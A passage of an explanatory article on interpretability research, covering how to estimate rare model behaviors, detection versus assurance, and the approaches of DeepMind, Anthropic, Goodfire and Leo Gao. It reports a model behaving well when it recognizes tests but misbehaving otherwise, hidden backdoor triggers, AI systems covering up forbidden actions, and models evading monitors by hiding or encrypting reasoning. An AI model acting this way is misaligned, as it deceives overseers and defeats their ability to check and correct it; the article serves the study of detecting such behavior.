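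Parulekar and Liu propose a method that moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to the target. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older extrapolation could do better because it erred on the high side, which a team worried about a catastrophic behavior might reasonably prefer.

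The Alignment Research Center has continued this line of work. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that estimating a network's expected output from its weights, without running any inputs, can be much more efficient than sampling. The networks in that study had random weights, so they had not learned any features.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

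Closed models require a method that uses only prompts and answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They measure how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short, mostly meaningless prompt.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,719. Another round raised this to 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000, so the estimate was

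0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This is about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 answers, while the same number of random prompts would have produced the event only about once.

The result depends strongly on how the researchers generate the prompts. For one Nvidia model, two ways of generating them gave probabilities of 54.5% and 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as rates for ordinary use. The method also needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as the length of an answer. If a model behaves perfectly until a particular phrase appears, the method has no intermediate steps to follow.

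### Three ways a rare output can arise

A rare output can arise from a rare feature, an unusual combination of common features, or many weak effects that add up. None of these studies traced its rare outputs to features, so nobody knows which of these causes is most common. How well an explanation of the most important features accounts for a rare output would depend heavily on its cause.

If a behavior depends on a feature that fires once in ten million queries, a list of the top features will almost certainly leave that feature out, because its average importance is tiny. The dictionary may not even have a latent for it. Ordinary tests and forecasts from small tests will usually miss the behavior too. This could happen with a model that someone has trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger.

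More testing may reduce this risk only slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, calculate how often a model would produce an item that appeared exactly once among m training examples. By a standard result in statistics, this is also roughly the chance that the next item is one the sample never contained. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^s, with s above 1, the chance is proportional to

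m^(1/s − 1)

For computer code, with a measured exponent s of 1.5, cutting the chance to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many examples. For a collection of stories, with an exponent of about 1.1, it takes roughly ten billion times as many. These exponents describe words, but if features follow a similar pattern, even a very large test will leave out many rare features, though most of them are probably harmless.

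A rare output can come from an unusual combination of features. Suppose five features are each present on 4% of queries, independently of one another. All five occur together on about one query in ten million. Someone reading a list of the top features could see all five and still have no warning, because even 100 features can form about 75 million groups of five.

An explanation would have to describe how the features interact, and someone would have to work out what behavior results. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used their bracket-counting circuit to predict an error on very long lists before they had seen it. But that circuit had only a few important parts. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between 1,000 neurons to reproduce most of a simple grammatical behavior, so an explanation might have to cover a great many interactions.

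A model might also produce a rare output when thousands of small influences happen to push the same way. Suppose their sum follows a bell curve, and the behavior occurs when the sum is at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in ten million queries. The table shows how rare the behavior would appear if an explanation covered only the strongest influences and fixed the rest at their average values.

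| Share of variance explained | Apparent frequency of the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 99% | 1 in 12 million |
| 90% | 1 in 47 million |
| 80% | 1 in 330 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10 trillion |

An explanation that covers half of the variance makes the behavior look a million times rarer than it is. One that covers 90% could predict typical outputs well, but its estimate of how often the behavior occurs is still almost five times too low.

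Correcting this error doesn't require an explanation of every weak influence. If the weak influences are independent, we can treat them as random noise and need to know only their combined variance, which brings the estimate back to one in ten million. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation uses similar reasoning. Parulekar and Liu's results show how this reasoning can fail, since parts of a model's activations that look unrelated may still vary together at extreme values. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues are also most likely to work in this case, because many ordinary queries will come part of the way to the threshold.

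## DeepMind, Anthropic and Goodfire on whether to aim for a complete explanation

Interpretability teams have to choose their projects without knowing where most of a model's dangerous behavior comes from. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain everything in a model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, thinks explaining nearly everything is now realistic. Part of the disagreement is about what the explanations are for.

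### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A team can use an explanation to detect a problem or to gain assurance, meaning good grounds to believe the model has no such problem. Detecting a problem takes only one sign of it. If a deceptive plan involves 20 of a model's features and a monitor watches a random 10% of all features, the chance that it watches at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

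Assurance requires a much more complete explanation. Suppose 100 different mechanisms could each make the model deceive people, and the explanation has a 99% chance of covering each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it covers all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would take a 99.95% chance for each mechanism.

In practice, teams explain prominent features rather than a random selection. That helps if deceptive plans usually involve at least one prominent feature, but if all 20 features in a plan are obscure, the monitor won't detect the plan.

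A team could leave some features unexplained if it could limit their combined effect. Suppose the model prefers the safe answer by 5 logits, and 1,000 unexplained features can each shift that preference by 0.01. If each is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, the total shift will typically be about 0.3, which is too small to change the answer. But if all of them push towards the dangerous answer, the total shift is 10 and the preference reverses. To guarantee the safe answer, the team would have to show that no input makes enough of the features push towards the dangerous one to reverse the preference.

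Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was especially hopeful about assurance in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which would have to include ones nobody has invented yet.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that anyone will reach a complete explanation. In a September 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models are too complex for researchers to understand well enough to give robust guarantees. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

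Nanda's argument is about reliability, and it leaves interpretability with plenty of uses. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security hole in important monitoring code. This could be sabotage or confusion. Investigators would need to explain that one action well enough to persuade other people, which is far easier than proving that the model never deceives anyone.

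### DeepMind's proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why DeepMind's team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made. Most existing methods also struggled with large models acting in complex environments and writing long chains of reasoning, which is the behavior that now matters most. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to test many safety questions directly.

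Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The usual tests found no misaligned behavior because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference from the activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here and that a very simple method had worked.

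This is a good case for detection but provides little assurance. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. A behavior with a rare trigger could also stay hidden even if the model treated every conversation as real.

The team now ties each project to a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and to a proxy task, an objective test they can run today. Proxy tasks include finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one, stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but Nanda's team tries to check after two weeks whether an objective task can confirm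 their findings.

The team adopted this rule in large part because of its work on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024, Nanda and colleagues mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. Their scores improved, but they could not say how low the error had to be or what a lower error allowed anyone to do. They learned much more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests. Nanda concludes that dictionaries are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

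A proxy task has to represent a problem that someone can already describe. DeepMind's approach therefore works best if serious problems show up in behavior, or in prominent directions, early enough for researchers to build tasks around them. It helps less with a danger that depends on a feature nobody has seen activate. The best argument for the approach is that partial understanding already helps with real audits, while nobody has a method that deals with the whole tail. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and they don't want it to stop.

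*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes the way this approach measures success. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that only read a model's outputs, but have to beat them on the same scores. Work then survives if it improves a score, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The critics have a point about the long tail, because if explaining it takes ten years with little to show along the way, a team that checks for practical results every few weeks will probably give up.

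### Anthropic's turn to monitoring

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult to produce. Over the past year, the team has focused more on research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and on how models think at other levels of abstraction.

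Lindsey argues largely from new needs. Developers often look for misbehavior by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this works less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

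Translating activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, has proved easier than a complete decomposition. Anthropic is beginning to base its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

An unreliable monitor can still be valuable as an extra check. Suppose reading a model's outputs misses 20% of dangerous actions and an internal monitor misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 10%. But if the internal monitor misses every action that reading the outputs misses, the total stays at 20%. The approach therefore depends on harmful thoughts being prominent inside the model even when the model doesn't write them down. That seems plausible for a deliberate plan, which has to guide many steps, but less so for a harmful answer that comes from thousands of weak influences, because there may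 be no single thought to detect.

Anthropic does not wait for a complete explanation of its models before judging whether they are safe enough to use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in the models the report covers. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how these models were trained, and the company's alignment assessment.

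For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, however, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, which is weaker than claiming that the problem is unlikely to exist. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Rare features and unusual combinations matter most for this kind of problem, since a model that misbehaves everywhere would be much easier to catch.

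### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

Cammarata argues that most neurons make sense as they are, and that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence for superposition. Complete explanation looked so hard partly because researchers assumed that superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. They would then need dictionaries, which have missing latents, split features and reconstruction errors.

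Some of the best support comes from InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

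Cammarata also reexamined the circuit, found with Chris Olah in 2019, that introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car feature there, later neurons should have read the combination back out, but none did.

The estimates for language models are more preliminary. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a "pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

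Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have started with a single concept and expanded from it, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Weak activations often fit this pattern too. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

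If this holds generally, the tail would be much less of a problem, because someone who understood a neuron's strong activations would have a rough idea of its weak ones without examining every case. The companion study by Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, although some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the percentages, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so even at face value the percentages leave 2–4%, or between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, unexplained. These may all be harmless, but anyone guaranteeing the model's safety would have to show that they are.

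Legible neurons would also be only weak evidence against superposition in the rest of the network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition. For instance, a network with two neurons could store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network had room for both. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

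Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right, because the MLP neurons may be legible while the signals between them are still compressed. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running total of activations that passes between layers, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

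Another old objection is that a neuron's contribution might mean different things to different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That makes one description per neuron more useful.

The number of neurons remains a problem, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more of them on each token. Cammarata hopes to handle the scale by having AI agents run the experiments. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that people can build frontier systems to be understandable, and that the open question is whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use.

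Cammarata's optimism about the tail assumes that the unexplained neurons and weak activations resemble those researchers already understand. The evidence makes this more believable than it was in 2023, but researchers have mostly examined strong activations on ordinary text.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious aim within a week of DeepMind's post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of personal opinion rather than OpenAI's position, Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger. Printing a few values at a time to find a fault often gives a programmer a confusing and misleading picture, while a debugger can quickly reveal that several assumptions were wrong. Likewise, when a model's behavior fits more than one explanation, understanding its mechanisms could show whether it is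 scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims.

Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply when AI systems are very different from today's. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. People who understand the method are more likely to see which changes would break it.

DeepMind's researchers worry that ambitious work lacks good feedback, but Gao thinks it can have strict tests. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues did this for one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron at once would be much harder, because small errors would build up across layers. Another test is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the behavior stays the same. Gao says every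 existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

In 2022, researchers explained indirect object identification in GPT-2 with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't direct, because OpenAI trained those models to be interpretable, but Gao thinks the techniques can probably be extended to existing models. A fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, would be an important milestone. Researchers could then look for patterns that recur in larger models.

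Gao's plan requires either that training can shorten the tail of today's models or that much of the tail repeats a manageable number of patterns, so that people don't have to examine every item in it one by one. The circuits in weight-sparse models offer some evidence for the first possibility, though these models take a lot of computation. Nobody has demonstrated the second for a whole language model.

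One commenter on Gao's post thought even a modest form of the goal was unattainable, because no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Given enough time, a person could perhaps answer any single question about the system. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the system invalidates it, which would again require considering all the detail. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments would be enough, but found this harder to believe because of self-repair and components that push against the right answer.

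Other commenters used the reliability argument against the pragmatic approach. When developers use a signal of misbehavior to change a model, they also create pressure for the model to hide that signal. In the worst case, one wrote, an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late. A detector that relies on a few prominent features would be especially vulnerable, because the model could move the computation outside those features. Deeper understanding might be more robust, since researchers could trace a problem to its cause instead of suppressing one sign of it. That is a good reason to keep working on complete explanations, even though they are hard to obtain.

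A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether each small region of a model's possible inputs might have a valid explanation even though no single explanation covers them all. Li and Subramani's results make this a serious possibility, because the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt even within one simple task. If that is true, a team could explain every prompt it examined and still have no basis for predicting what the model would do on an unfamiliar one.
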